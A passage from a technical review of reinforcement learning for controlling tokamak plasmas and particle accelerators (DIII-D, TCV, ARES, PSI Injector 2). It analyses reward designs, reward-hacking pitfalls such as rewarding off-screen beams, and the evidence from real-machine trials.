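Many offline RL methods go further and subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the models disagree. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that these penalties are rules of thumb without formal guarantees. They instead train the policy against the least favourable model that fits the data. But Sonker and colleagues got better results without a penalty when they compared 13 methods on simulated rotation control. Proximal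 policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, trained on the ensemble with no penalty and had the lowest error, 29.5. A well-known penalty method had an error of 84.6, and the method of Chen and colleagues had the highest, 91.4. Sonker and colleagues think the penalties made the policies too cautious. However, they tested the policies on the average prediction of the same 25 models, so the test could not reveal whether a policy exploited a mistake common to all of them.

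### A reward with a threshold on tearing risk

The best-known policy trained in a learned model of DIII-D is designed to keep the plasma pressure high without triggering a tearing instability. In a stable plasma, the magnetic field lines lie on nested surfaces. A tearing instability breaks and reconnects them, which lets energy escape and often ends in a disruption. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but tends to make tearing more likely.

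Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained their policy in a model that predicts two numbers 25 ms ahead. One is the normalised pressure β_N, which compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field. The other is the "tearability" T, a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of tearing. The reward is

R = β_N if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise,

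where k is a threshold chosen by the designers. The policy reads five profiles and sets two things: the total power of the neutral beams, which fire fast atoms into the plasma to heat it, and the triangularity, which measures how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is.

The team first ran DIII-D under conventional control. With a target pressure of 2.3, a tearing instability appeared at 2.6 s and the plasma disrupted at 3.1 s. The plasma stayed stable at a target of 1.7. They then tested policies with three different thresholds, running one discharge for each.

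| Threshold k | Behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Tearability below 0.2 until 5 s | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 0.5 | Tearability just below 0.5 | Stable until the planned end |
| 0.7 | Higher pressure early on, tearability near 0.7 after 3.5 s | Stable until the planned end |

The policy with k = 0.5 also achieved more pressure over the whole discharge than the stable conventional run. The tearability values are weaker evidence than the outcomes, because the policy was trained to score well on the kind of model that produces them.

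The most cautious policy failed because its training had left out a limit. Operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. The model forecast the instability 300 ms before the disruption and the policy tried to cut the beam power, but it was already at the minimum. A low threshold makes this failure more likely because the policy keeps reducing power, which leaves less to cut later. Training with the minimum in place might have taught the policy to keep some power in reserve or to rely more on the plasma's shape.

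In another discharge, with added microwave heating, an unrelated fault disturbed the plasma current. The policy brought the tearability back down, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low.

### What the threshold trades away

At any single step, an action that stays below the threshold always earns a higher reward than one that crosses it, because β_N is always positive and k − T is never above zero. With a fixed penalty, a large enough gain in β_N could outweigh the penalty for crossing.

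Below the threshold, though, a larger safety margin doesn't increase the reward. With k = 0.5, a plasma with a pressure of 2.0 and a tearability of 0.1 earns 2.0, while one with a pressure of 2.1 and a tearability of 0.49 earns 2.1. The policy should therefore prefer the second plasma, which has 5% more pressure but almost no margin.

That margin matters because the profiles contain measurement errors. Seo and colleagues estimate that a 10% error in electron density changes the tearability by about 20%, which could easily move a plasma from 0.49 to above 0.5. A lower k restores some margin but reduces the pressure in every discharge, including those that would have been stable anyway. Making the reward fall gradually as T approaches k would encourage the policy to keep T further below k, but would again require choosing how much pressure to give up for a given reduction in risk. Three discharges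 are too few to establish Seo and colleagues' conclusion that a moderate threshold works best, especially as the lack of a power limit explains the failure at 0.2.

### Tracking a whole profile

Sonker and colleagues instead tried to match the rotation profile to a target curve. The reward for their first policy was the negative squared difference between the actual and target profiles. On DIII-D, the policy adjusted the beams and gas sensibly when the target changed, but the rotation stayed consistently off target. They attributed this error mainly to a difference between the measurements used in training and those available during a discharge.

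*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version that addresses both the offset and the measurements. The team fitted 25 models to about 16,000 discharges, using steps of 20 ms. Most of the discharges lasted four to five seconds. They trained separate policies for rotation and electron temperature. Each policy adjusts the beam power near the centre and away from it, the gas supply, and the microwave heating.

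The reward at each step is

R = −‖e‖² − 0.1(Δβ_N)² − 0.2‖I‖², with Iₜ = 0.9Iₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

Here e is the difference between the target and actual profiles, and ‖e‖² is the sum of its squares along the profile. Δβ_N is the difference between the present normalised pressure and its average over the main phase of the discharge. Cutting the beams slows the rotation but also lowers the pressure, so this term discourages the policy from reaching its target rotation in a way that lowers the pressure. The team chose the weight of 0.1 through tuning and discussions with fusion experts.

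The last term works like the integral part of a PID controller. I is a running total of past errors that shrinks by a tenth at each step. If the error stays constant, I grows towards 10e and the last term towards 0.2 × 100 = 20 times the squared error, so the total penalty per step grows towards 21 times the squared error. If an error of the same size switches sign at every step, the penalty is only about 1.06 times the squared error, because the positive and negative errors nearly cancel in I. The reward is therefore much higher for oscillation around the target than for a steady offset of the same size, and it has no term that penalizes rapid changes in heating.

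It also has no term for tearing or any other instability. The team limits the risk partly by taking targets from other discharges in the same experimental session. This keeps the targets achievable, but the plasma could still become unstable on the way to them.

The policy also receives a summary of the plasma's recent history, which a small network learns to extract from the memories of the 25 models. In simulation, this summary improved the return for rotation from −383 to −298 (closer to zero is better). Giving the policy the elapsed time instead improved it to −316, about four fifths of the gain.

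To check for model exploitation, the team repeated the tests in a transformer, a model with a different design. The policy with the summary still did best. The policy that received the time and the policy with its own trained memory had both beaten a policy with neither in the original models, but they did worse than it in the transformer. Some of their advantage evidently depended on the models used in training. The transformer learned from the same discharges, so it could not reveal errors caused by gaps in the archive.

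### Imitating the real-time diagnostics

After a discharge, DIII-D's analysis software can combine the measurements into smooth, physically consistent profiles. During a discharge, the control system needs estimates within milliseconds, and these are noisier. The team tried to fit the plasma models to the real-time estimates, but the noise was too great, so they had to train the models on the smooth profiles and run the policy on the noisy estimates.

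Their solution is a converter, a network that turns a smooth profile into an imitation of the real-time estimate. It was trained on about 5,000 discharges for which both versions were recorded, and it predicts both the average and the spread of the real-time values. During training, the policy receives only the converter's output, while the plasma model, the reward and the critic use the smooth profiles. The policy therefore learns to control the best available estimate of the plasma using a worse estimate as input.

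The team then tested the policies on imitation real-time readings.

| Task | Return without converter in training | Return with converter in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −1032 | −405 |
| Electron temperature | −353 | −247 |

For rotation, the policy trained without the converter did much worse on noisy profiles, scoring −1032 compared with −298 on smooth ones. Training with the converter recovered most of the loss, and the transformer model gave a similar result.

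The test favours the converter because the same network supplied the noise in training and testing. In a separate check on recorded real-time data, Sonker and colleagues gave the policy both the real estimate and the converter's imitation for the same moments. The two sets of actions had a correlation of 0.97, and for rotation 83% of the actions based on real data fell within the range produced using the converter. This is evidence that the converter imitates ordinary noise well, but it does not cover a sensor that fails or produces readings unlike any on record.

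### Two discharges on DIII-D

The team tested each of the two final policies in one discharge. Both took control at 1.5 s, the target changed at 2.5 s, and the measurements below cover the period up to 4 s.

| | Rotation | Electron temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of target | 139.5 km/s | 1.395 keV |
| Root-mean-square error | 27.4 km/s | 0.722 keV |
| Error divided by target | 0.196 | 0.518 |
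| Average bias | +10.1 km/s | +0.561 keV |

The rotation discharge began with a large spike in the measured rotation, which Sonker and colleagues attribute largely to diagnostic errors. The policy responded by reducing the off-centre beam power, and by 2.2 s the rotation had fallen too far. The policy then used microwave heating to raise it again. When the target changed, the policy lowered the central beam power and kept the microwaves on. Changing the reward would not have prevented the excessive drop in rotation, because the policy was correcting a rotation that the plasma probably did not have.

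In the other discharge, the electron temperature was already rising sharply when the policy took over. The policy cut the off-centre beams at once, and sharp changes to both beam settings after 2.5 s brought the temperature down. It left the microwaves off because the plasma was already too hot. The temperature was still 0.561 keV, or about 40%, above the target on average. The mean absolute error was 0.579 keV, so nearly all of the error was in one direction. The integral term was meant to prevent this kind of offset, but it only affects what the policy learns when it trains in the models.

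The two discharges show that the policies can run on DIII-D's real control system and that their actions mostly push the plasma in the right direction. Each policy needs only 0.29 ms to choose an action, well within the 20 ms control cycle. But the team did not run a conventional controller, or a policy trained without the converter, under the same conditions, so the discharges cannot show whether the converter helped on the machine. They also provide little evidence of reliability, because a policy that failed in one discharge out of five would still get through two in a row 64% of the time. Sonker and colleagues themselves describe the discharges as demonstrations.

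Training did not include sensor or actuator dropouts, although both are common. The microwave sources and neutral beams both had problems in the session for the earlier rotation policy. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework that runs learned controllers and provides some protection against such faults. It checks, for example, that temperatures are positive and measurements are recent, though a false spike could pass such simple checks. If an essential input fails, the controller sends no command, but Rothstein and colleagues warn that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action. PACMAN also clamps every command to a permitted range.

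### Keeping limits under uncertain dynamics on TCV

At the end of a discharge, operators reduce the plasma's current and energy. This ramp-down is risky because it often pushes the plasma towards several stability limits at once. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used RL to plan ramp-downs for high-pressure plasmas on TCV. Their policy depends only on time, so operators program its output in advance as a fixed schedule that does not react to measurements.

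The team had only 311 discharges for the main training, and only five from the high-pressure conditions they wanted. They compensated by building physics into the model. It calculates the change in stored energy as heating minus losses, and uses neural networks for the parts that are hard to derive. One network corrects the standard formula for how long the plasma holds its energy, but can change the result by at most 25%. This makes extreme predictions less likely than in a model without built-in physics.

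The reward consists of a fixed penalty for every time step, penalties that grow with the remaining energy and current, and penalties for breaking limits on density, pressure, the edge safety factor and the growth rate of the vertical instability. Because every term is negative and a run ends only when the plasma reaches the target current and energy or time runs out, shutting the plasma down quickly increases the total reward.

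The training program simulates many versions of the plasma in parallel, with different starting conditions and dynamics. It applies a penalty only if the probability of breaking a limit exceeds 5%, so a schedule that breaks one in 4% of the simulated cases isn't penalized. Without this allowance, the ramp-down would have to be very slow to stay within the limits even in the rarest bad case, and a very slow ramp-down carries its own risks. The probability accounts only for the uncertainties that the designers included.

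In one discharge, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, the growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold, and the plasma disrupted. The designers had not accounted for errors in this gap. Once they did, the new schedule kept the plasma closer to the outer wall, which helps to stabilise it. A later discharge had similar gap errors, but its growth rate barely changed.

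The last five of the experiment's nine discharges ended at low current and energy. Two of these five started at 170 kA, 20% above the original current, a level for which the team had no ramp-down data. One of the two began with a tearing instability and lost beam power. The model included neither, but the discharge still ended without a disruption. The nine discharges ended with significantly less stored energy than five earlier ones, but Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and TCV changes over time. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple and a human expert with access to the same fast simulator might have found similar ones.

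## Steering and focusing the beam of the ARES linear accelerator

ARES is a research accelerator at DESY in Hamburg that produces very short bunches of electrons with energies up to 154 MeV. When operators start it up or change its mode, they have to adjust several magnets until the beam has the right position and size. Researchers at DESY and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained a policy to do this and compared it with Bayesian optimisation, a widely used automatic method that needs no training beforehand. The physics of this beam is much simpler than that of a tokamak plasma, so a simulator can be fast and reasonably accurate.

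### Five magnets and four measurements

The beam passes through three quadrupole magnets, which focus it, and two steering magnets, which move it sideways and up or down. It then hits a screen that glows where the electrons land. Software fits a bell-shaped curve to the camera image to measure the spot's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. The operator chooses a target for each. *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (Kaiser, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measures success by the average absolute difference between the four measurements and their targets. The screen is accurate to about 20 µm.

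The magnets do not act independently, because a quadrupole also steers any beam that passes through it off-centre. Changing the focus therefore moves the spot by an amount that depends on the magnets' misalignment and the incoming beam, neither of which operators can easily measure. The policy's only inputs are 13 numbers: the four beam measurements, their four targets and the five magnet settings.

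At each step, the policy outputs a change to each magnet's setting, up to 10% of a fixed range. *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control* (Kaiser, 2025) reports that policies that chose the settings directly worked in simulation but failed on ARES. One reason is hysteresis, in which a magnet's iron core keeps some magnetisation, so the same current can produce different fields depending on the currents applied before. A policy that outputs changes can correct the remaining error, much as a human operator does.

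### What each part of the reward does

The reward depends on E, a weighted average of the four errors in which errors in size count twice as much as errors in position. If a step changes the error from E₁ to E₂, the reward is

r = ln E₁ − ln E₂ if the error falls, and r = 2(ln E₁ − ln E₂) otherwise.

The table shows how the logarithm and the doubling change the reward for three steps.

| Change in error | Plain improvement | With logarithm | With logarithm and doubling |
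|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 µm | 500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 40 to 20 µm | 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 to 40 µm | −20 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

Without the logarithm, halving a large error earns 25 times as much reward as halving a small one. Kaiser found that policies trained this way moved quickly towards the target but stopped before the error was as small as the screen could measure. The logarithm fixed this by rewarding every halving equally. The TCV team had a similar problem because their original reward did not distinguish between shape errors below 0.5 cm.

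Doubling the penalty for making the beam worse discourages detours. Without doubling, the policy can make the beam much worse and then recover most of the lost reward by improving it again, passing through states that may be dangerous. Suppose the only way to reduce the error from 100 µm to 20 µm passes through 200 µm. The discount factor was 0.55, so without doubling the detour's return would be −0.69 + 0.55 × 2.30 = 0.57, and the policy would take it. With doubling, the return is −1.39 + 1.27 = −0.12, so the policy would do better to stay at 100 µm. Doubling also made training faster.

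Like any penalty, the doubling discourages the behavior it penalizes but doesn't prevent it. Kaiser preferred it to explicit constraints, which engineers would have to write anew for each task. The reward depends only on the beam spot on the screen, with no term for electrons lost along the way or for wear on the magnets.

Moving back and forth around the target also loses reward. Even so, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023), the earlier version of the comparison, reports that policies from several training runs occasionally made the magnet settings oscillate, so that the beam swung around its target. The team did not find the cause. Because oscillation lowers the reward, this was a failure to learn the rewarded behaviour rather than reward hacking.

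### When the beam leaves the screen

Bayesian optimisation at ARES had a problem similar to the first section's example of reward hacking, in which faulty camera software rewarded a policy for losing the beam. When the beam is out of view, the software still fits a curve to the image and returns false measurements. Kaiser and colleagues found that when the score was based only on the difference from the target, some off-screen settings scored well and the optimiser converged towards them.

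They added 10 to the score when the beam was visible on the screen and subtracted 10 when it was not. The rest of the score is the negative logarithm of the error, so this difference of 20 outweighs even a millionfold difference in error. This removed the incentive to move the beam off the screen. But the penalty is the same everywhere off the screen, so it does not indicate which way to move the beam back, and the optimiser could take many arbitrary steps before the beam reappeared.

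The policy's reward had no such term. During training, the simulator always gave the policy the beam's true position, however far away it was. When the beam was outside a screen's limited view, the policy usually brought it back within a few steps, presumably by inferring its position from the magnet settings.

The policy failed badly at least once in simulation. Kaiser reports 300 simulated runs with a limited view, in which the policy's median final error was 7 µm but the mean was 4,768 µm, with a standard deviation of 82,170 µm. Those figures fit a single run that ended more than a metre off target. A real beam would have hit the wall of its pipe long before that. The mean of the smallest errors reached during each run was 13 µm, so the failed run had come within a millimetre of its target before the error grew. Returning to the best settings found during the run would have brought the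 beam back to that distance.

### Other rewards for the same task

*Applying Reinforcement Learning to Particle Accelerators*, a teaching notebook from the RL4AA collaboration, lists several other rewards for a simplified version of the task under the heading "What could go wrong?". As an exercise, readers predict how policies trained on these rewards will behave. Two specification failures are apparent from the formulas alone.

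One reward is minus the sum of all pixel values in the camera image, with no term for the target. A dark image scores zero, the maximum, so the best policy loses the beam or spreads it beyond the edges of the screen.

Another reward adds each reduction in error, divided by the initial error, and subtracts 1 for every step. The improvements can total at most 1, which offsets the penalty for a single step, so even a perfect policy would score about −24 over 25 steps. The run ends if the beam leaves the screen. A policy that steers it off immediately loses 1 for the step plus a penalty for the larger error, usually far less than 24 in total. Duburcq and colleagues described this early-termination trap for walking robots.

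### Training for a machine nobody can measure exactly

The policy trained for 6 million steps. Each step on ARES takes 10 to 20 seconds, because the magnets have to settle and the camera has to take several images, so training on the accelerator would have taken about three years of continuous beam time. The team instead wrote a simulator, Cheetah, which treats each magnet as a matrix multiplication and by default ignores the repulsion between electrons. Training in Cheetah took about 14 hours, compared with an estimated 14 days in a conventional simulator. A later version of the training setup took less than an hour.

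Cheetah agrees with a detailed simulator to within 1% for bunches with a charge below 1 picocoulomb (pC). The comparison tests on ARES used bunches of 2.6 to 29.9 pC, in which the repulsion between electrons, which Cheetah neglects, is stronger.

Domain randomisation trained the policy to handle unknown misalignments and incoming beams. At the start of each simulated run, the training program randomly shifted the quadrupoles and screen by up to 0.5 mm. It also chose a new incoming beam, up to 1 mm off-centre, with a size between 10 and 500 µm and an energy between 80 and 160 MeV. These ranges were wider than the team's estimates for the real machine. Each run also had a new target, so that one policy could produce any beam an operator might reasonably request. The policy was not given the misalignments or the incoming beam's parameters, and had to respond to their effects on the screen.

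*Learning-based Optimisation of Particle Accelerators Under Partial Observability Without Real-World Training* first described this method in 2022. The policy transferred zero-shot to ARES, but Kaiser and colleagues report that many earlier policies did well in simulation and sometimes did not work at all on the accelerator.

Kaiser tested three policies that differed only in the random numbers used in training. In simulation, their median final errors were 6 to 10 µm. On ARES, in up to 200 trials of 30 steps, they were 28, 29 and 51 µm. The policies came within 40 µm of the target in 66%, 61% and 45% of the real trials, compared with about 90% of the simulated ones. The screen's limited accuracy explains part of this drop, and Kaiser suspects that the policies had also adapted too closely to the simulator. The policy with the lowest error in simulation had the highest error on ARES, which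 is a reason to train several policies and test each on the machine.

The team also compared the three policies with two expert operators on a single target. The operators reached a median error of 39 µm in an average of 18 minutes, while the policies reached 60 µm in 1.1 minutes. The operators spent most of the extra time on fine adjustments at the end. One target is too few to rank the operators and policies on accuracy, but the difference in speed is large.

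### The comparison with Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation learns during tuning. After each measurement, it updates a statistical model of how the score depends on the magnet settings. For any untried setting, the model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty. The optimiser then tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement over the best score so far, which may have a high predicted score or a large uncertainty.

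Kaiser and colleagues ran both methods on 300 simulated trials of 150 steps each. They then repeated 22 of the targets on ARES over nine days, running the two methods back to back to keep conditions similar. To save beam time, they gave the policy 50 steps and Bayesian optimisation 75. The table combines their results with figures from Kaiser for the error at the last step. All errors and step counts are medians, and the step counts include only trials that came within 40 µm of the target.

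| | RL policy, simulation | Bayesian, simulation | RL policy, ARES | Bayesian, ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest error during the run (µm) | 4 | 45 | 24 | 44 |
| Error at the last step (µm) | 7 | 566 | 34 | 251 |
| Trials within 40 µm | 92% | 43% | 55% | 45% |
| Steps to get within 40 µm | 7 | 40 | 12 | 45 |

The large errors at the last step make Bayesian optimisation look worse than it is. It keeps exploring after it has found a good setting, so operators normally return to the best one at the end. Because of hysteresis and noise on ARES, the error after returning differed from the original by a median of 11 µm and at most 42 µm. The smallest error each method reached is therefore the fairer comparison for tuning, although the policy has the practical advantage that operators can stop it at almost any time.

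On that measure, the policy won 96% of the simulated trials but only 13 of the 22 on ARES. If the two methods were equally good, the policy would still win at least 13 of 22 trials about a quarter of the time, so the ARES trials leave its advantage in accuracy uncertain. The evidence on speed is stronger, since 12 steps take two to four minutes on ARES and 45 steps take about 8 to 15 minutes.

The test conditions also helped Bayesian optimisation. Before each session, the team centred the beam in the quadrupoles so that it started on the screen. In simulations with a limited view, skipping this step raised Bayesian optimisation's median smallest error from 23 to 38 µm, while the policy's stayed at 4 µm.

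Kaiser and colleagues also simulated two changes partway through a run. When the incoming beam changed suddenly after 40 of 80 steps, the mean final error was 18 µm for the policy and 350 µm for Bayesian optimisation, whose model still relied on measurements of the old beam. When one quadrupole failed midway, the error was 16 µm for the policy, which had never trained with a broken magnet, and 50 µm for Bayesian optimisation. Versions of Bayesian optimisation that account for time could follow slow drifts, but they need extra engineering.

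Bayesian optimisation moved the magnet settings back and forth more than the policy did, which increases hysteresis and sometimes caused faults in the magnets' power supplies. The team limited its steps to 10% of the range, the same limit as the policy's, and did not let it reverse the quadrupoles' polarity, which takes a long time. Other versions of Bayesian optimisation add safety constraints and try only settings that they predict to be safe.

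### When the simpler method is better

The policy's speed depends on work done before anyone uses it. Engineers need a fast simulator, a suitable reward and realistic ranges for domain randomisation, and must search for training settings that work. The trained policy may not transfer if the magnets' layout changes. It may also perform worse or fail if the beam energy is calibrated incorrectly, because the control system uses that energy to convert the policy's outputs into currents.

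Bayesian optimisation avoids most of this because it assumes nothing about what each magnet does. Open-source versions exist, and Kaiser and colleagues found that most of their versions worked about as well on ARES as in simulation once they had dealt with off-screen readings. The exception, a version tuned to explore less, did better in simulation but failed on the machine, where it could settle on a setting that had scored well only because of noise. Someone who understands the method may also need to adjust it slightly each time the task changes, whereas anyone can start a trained policy.

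Some of the differences come from the versions the team chose to compare. Giving Bayesian optimisation 100 measurements from a similar earlier task made it considerably faster, while the policy needed 6 million training steps. If the earlier task was too different, however, the optimiser improved quickly at first and then got stuck at a poor setting. Kaiser later reused the same reward and training settings for other sections of ARES, and trained policies across many magnet layouts to reduce the work for each new layout.

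Kaiser and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for new accelerators, layouts that change often, and tasks that operators will perform only a few times. It is also the natural choice where no fast simulator exists. RL suits a stable machine on which operators often repeat the same task. On ARES, the RL policy needed 33 fewer steps than Bayesian optimisation, which saves between 5.5 and 11 minutes per tuning. If the policy took 100 hours longer to build than Bayesian optimisation took to set up, recovering that time would take roughly 550 to 1,100 tunings. An hour of beam time may be worth many hours of engineering, which would reduce the number of tunings needed. But for a beamline that operators tune twice a month, 550 tunings would take more than 20 years.

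## Learning on a live cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institute

Training the ARES policy on the accelerator itself would have taken about three years of beam time. A team from the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland and the Swiss company Transmutex trained policies on a running proton cyclotron at PSI in a few hours each. Transmutex wants to drive a nuclear reactor with a similar machine. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes the 12-day campaign, in which the policies set off 88 interlocks while learning.

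In 2010, PSI specialists Mezger and Seidel wrote in *Control and Protection Aspects of the Megawatt Proton Accelerator at PSI* that a learning program could in principle take over the tuning. But they expected this to take a lot of work with no assurance of success, because the program would have to search many settings at once without tripping the machine.

### The cyclotron and its 14 settings

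Injector 2 accelerates protons from 0.87 to 72 MeV and normally passes them to a larger cyclotron. Four large magnets bend the protons into nearly circular orbits, and up to four resonators, which hold a rapidly oscillating voltage, push them forward on every turn. The orbits widen as the protons gain energy. After 60 to 89 turns, depending on the resonators' voltages, a magnet at the outer edge deflects the protons out of the machine. With more turns, the last few orbits lie closer together, so a small error is more likely to send protons into the extraction equipment.

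Each bunch of protons has to cross the resonators at the right moment in the voltage's cycle. Its phase is how early or late it arrives, in degrees of that cycle. *The High Intensity Proton Accelerator Facility* (Grillenberger, 2023) lists ten cycles per turn, or 3,600°. If the magnetic field is 0.01% too strong, the bunch therefore arrives roughly 0.36° earlier with each turn and is about 26° early after 72 turns. Eight probes between the centre and the edge measure the phase as this error builds up.

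The policy controls 14 settings: the current in the main magnet coils, the voltage of one resonator, and the currents in 12 trim coils, which correct the field locally. Its 14 inputs are the eight phases, two measurements of beam loss, the extracted beam current, an estimate of the number of turns, and the temperatures of the magnets and the bunker around them.

After a small change to the main coils, the phase takes about 60 s to settle. The team shortened this to 10 s by overshooting. To raise the current by 0.05 A, for example, the control program raises it by 0.10 A for seven seconds and then lowers it to the target. Without overshooting, the 535 steps that one policy needed would have taken almost nine hours, not counting the time to reset the machine between attempts. The learning algorithm, an actor-critic method like the one used for TCV, also stores every step and learns from it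 repeatedly.

### Three terms in one reward

The reward at each step is

R = R_beam + P_trim + P_interlock.

The first term measures the quality of the beam:

R_beam = −½ [tanh(E/10) + tanh(L/30)].

L is the beam loss above its minimal reference value, in nanoamperes (nA), and E is the weighted phase error,

E = √(Σ wᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ,ref)²),

where φᵢ is the phase at probe i and φᵢ,ref is its target. The weights wᵢ are 1 for the four inner probes and then 2, 3, 4 and 5 towards the edge, where phase errors do most to spoil extraction.

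The second term, P_trim, is −λ times the average absolute current in the 12 trim coils. Without it, a policy could leave the main field slightly wrong and compensate with large local corrections. The team chose λ in simulation. P_interlock is a large negative penalty applied whenever an interlock acts.

An attempt succeeds when the reward rises above −0.08. With E = 1 and L = 1 nA, the beam term is

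−½ [tanh(0.1) + tanh(0.033)] ≈ −½ (0.100 + 0.033) ≈ −0.066.

This meets the threshold if the trim-coil penalty is less than about 0.014. For small errors, a beam loss of 3 nA adds the same penalty as a weighted phase error of 1. If the phases are perfect and the trim coils are switched off, the threshold still allows a loss of about 4.8 nA, well below the machine's 30 nA warning level.

The printed formula doesn't quite match the stated goal. Haj Tahar and colleagues equate the threshold with phase errors of about 1°, but an error of 1° at the last probe alone gives E = 2.24 and a beam term of −0.11, which doesn't meet the threshold. Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues call E a root-mean-square error in their conference paper *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology*. That would mean dividing the sum by the total weight of 18 before taking the square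 root. An error of 1° at every probe would then give E = 1, which fits the published results much better.

The tanh function keeps the beam term between −1 and 0, so one very bad reading cannot undo what the policy has learned. But it flattens the reward when losses are high. Raising the loss from 3 to 6 nA lowers the reward by about 0.05, while raising it from 95 to 190 nA lowers it by less than 0.002. The interlock penalty has to discourage the worst losses, because the beam term barely changes among them.

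An episode ends when the policy succeeds or after 40 steps. Since every reward is negative, the policy gets a higher total reward by finishing early, as in the early-termination trap that Duburcq and colleagues described. Here, however, the policy can finish early only by tuning the beam, which is what the designers want.

### What made exploration tolerable

The most important precaution was to train the policies with a weak beam of 20 µA, one hundredth of the 2 mA at which operators set up each configuration. At 72 MeV, this reduces the beam's power from 144 kW to 1.4 kW. The beam also went straight to a dump after leaving Injector 2. According to Mezger and Seidel, the whole facility's beam at full power could melt stainless steel in about 10 milliseconds if steered wrongly. A weak beam also makes less of the equipment radioactive when it goes astray, and it is narrower, so the policy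 can move it further before it hits anything. The team did not go below 20 µA because the phase probes need enough beam to give reliable readings.

Before training, the researchers scanned the main coil current and the resonator voltage by hand to find the values at which interlocks began to trip, then restricted the policy to a range inside those boundaries. This rules out the worst individual settings, but the policy can still choose a bad combination of settings that are each within range.

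The team also tested the reward in a simulation of the beam before using it on the machine. Haj Tahar's workshop slides, *R&D for High Power Proton Cyclotrons* (2025), describe more than six weeks of development in simulation, where policies learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. If a reward had encouraged the wrong behaviour, the team could have found out without using beam time.

Finally, the team added its own layer of interlocks to PSI's standard protection. It acted when

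- a phase reading was invalid or out of range;
- beam losses exceeded a threshold or had no defined value;
- the extracted current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%.

After the first interlock, the program restored the last valid settings with a small random change, to keep the policy from oscillating around the same point. If a second interlock followed within 15 seconds, the program halted the policy and waited until the extracted current had stayed within 20% of its nominal value for at least 40 seconds.

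The Injector 2 setup treats an invalid reading as an interlock, so the agent is penalized for losing the measurement. This prevents a problem seen at ARES, where false camera readings gave some off-screen beams a good score.

The team could tolerate some interlocks because PSI's accelerators trip often anyway. *Forecasting Particle Accelerator Interruptions Using Logistic LASSO Regression* (Li, Snuverink and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,192 interlocks in 53 days of operation in 2019, or about 22 a day across the facility. About 25 seconds of beam time were lost to each one. At that rate, the 88 interlocks in training would have taken up about 37 minutes, although recovery after a double interlock took longer.

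### Five configurations

The team trained policies for five configurations, which differed in the number of turns the beam makes. With fewer working resonators, the beam gets a smaller push per turn and so makes more turns. In the table, a policy has converged when it solves every later episode in 10 steps or fewer. The hours include the reset before each episode, which typically took 40 seconds. The interlock counts cover the whole training run, with the number after convergence in brackets.

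| Turns | Resonators | Starting point | Steps to converge | Hours | Interlocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | From scratch | 535 | 4.0 | 21 (3) |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on past data | 291 | 2.3 | 12 (0) |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 turns | 1,117 | 5.8 | 51 (3) |
| 89 | 2 | Sources disagree | 114 | 0.9 | 0 (0) |
| 60 | 4 | From scratch | 217 | 2.1 | 4 (1) |

The final phases were within 1° to 1.5° of their targets in all five. At 72 turns, beam losses fell by nearly two orders of magnitude. Changing the algorithm's learning rate or exploration noise made little difference. The reward, the interlock penalties, the limits on the settings and the overshooting mattered much more.

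The interlocks became rarer but did not stop. The conference paper's text states that they disappeared after convergence at 72 turns, but its table lists three. Although a penalty teaches a policy to avoid interlocks it has already encountered, the policy keeps trying new settings throughout training.

### When a head start made things worse

The policy for 74 turns started as a copy of the one for 73, but it needed about 50 episodes to adapt and caused more than half of all the interlocks in the campaign, even though the two configurations look almost identical. Operators had lowered the voltage of one resonator from 401 to 371 kV and left the others nearly unchanged.

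Haj Tahar and colleagues blame the smaller gap between the last turns, which leaves less room for error. Their measurements also show that the phases at the outer probes respond more strongly to the main coils as the number of turns rises, and that this response depends on the other settings. A correction sized for 73 turns can therefore be wrong at 74, and the copied policy had to unlearn its old corrections before it could learn new ones.

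The copied policy set off more interlocks than the pretrained one mostly because it took almost four times as many steps to converge. Its interlock rate per step was only slightly higher. Before convergence, the policy set off an interlock about once every 23 steps at 74 turns, once every 24 at 73 turns and once every 30 at 72 turns.

The team describes training from scratch for the other four configurations but not for the 74-turn one, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the copied policy and how much from a harder configuration. Either way, the result does not support the paper's conclusion that starting from previous policies "substantially reduced adaptation time". A later summary, *First Experimental Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Barchetti and colleagues, 2026), describes transfer between nearby turn numbers as limited.

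This also weakens the case for RL over a simpler method, in which engineers move each setting slightly, record how the phases respond, and use the resulting matrix to calculate corrections. Haj Tahar and colleagues chose RL partly because such a matrix holds only near the conditions where it was measured, so operators would have to remeasure it for each configuration. But their policies also needed new training for each configuration, which took hours. Moving 14 settings one at a time and waiting a minute after each would take about a quarter of an hour, although a careful measurement would take longer. A policy could still do better over a wide range of conditions within one configuration, where the matrix also changes, but the campaign did not test this.

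### Pretraining on past data

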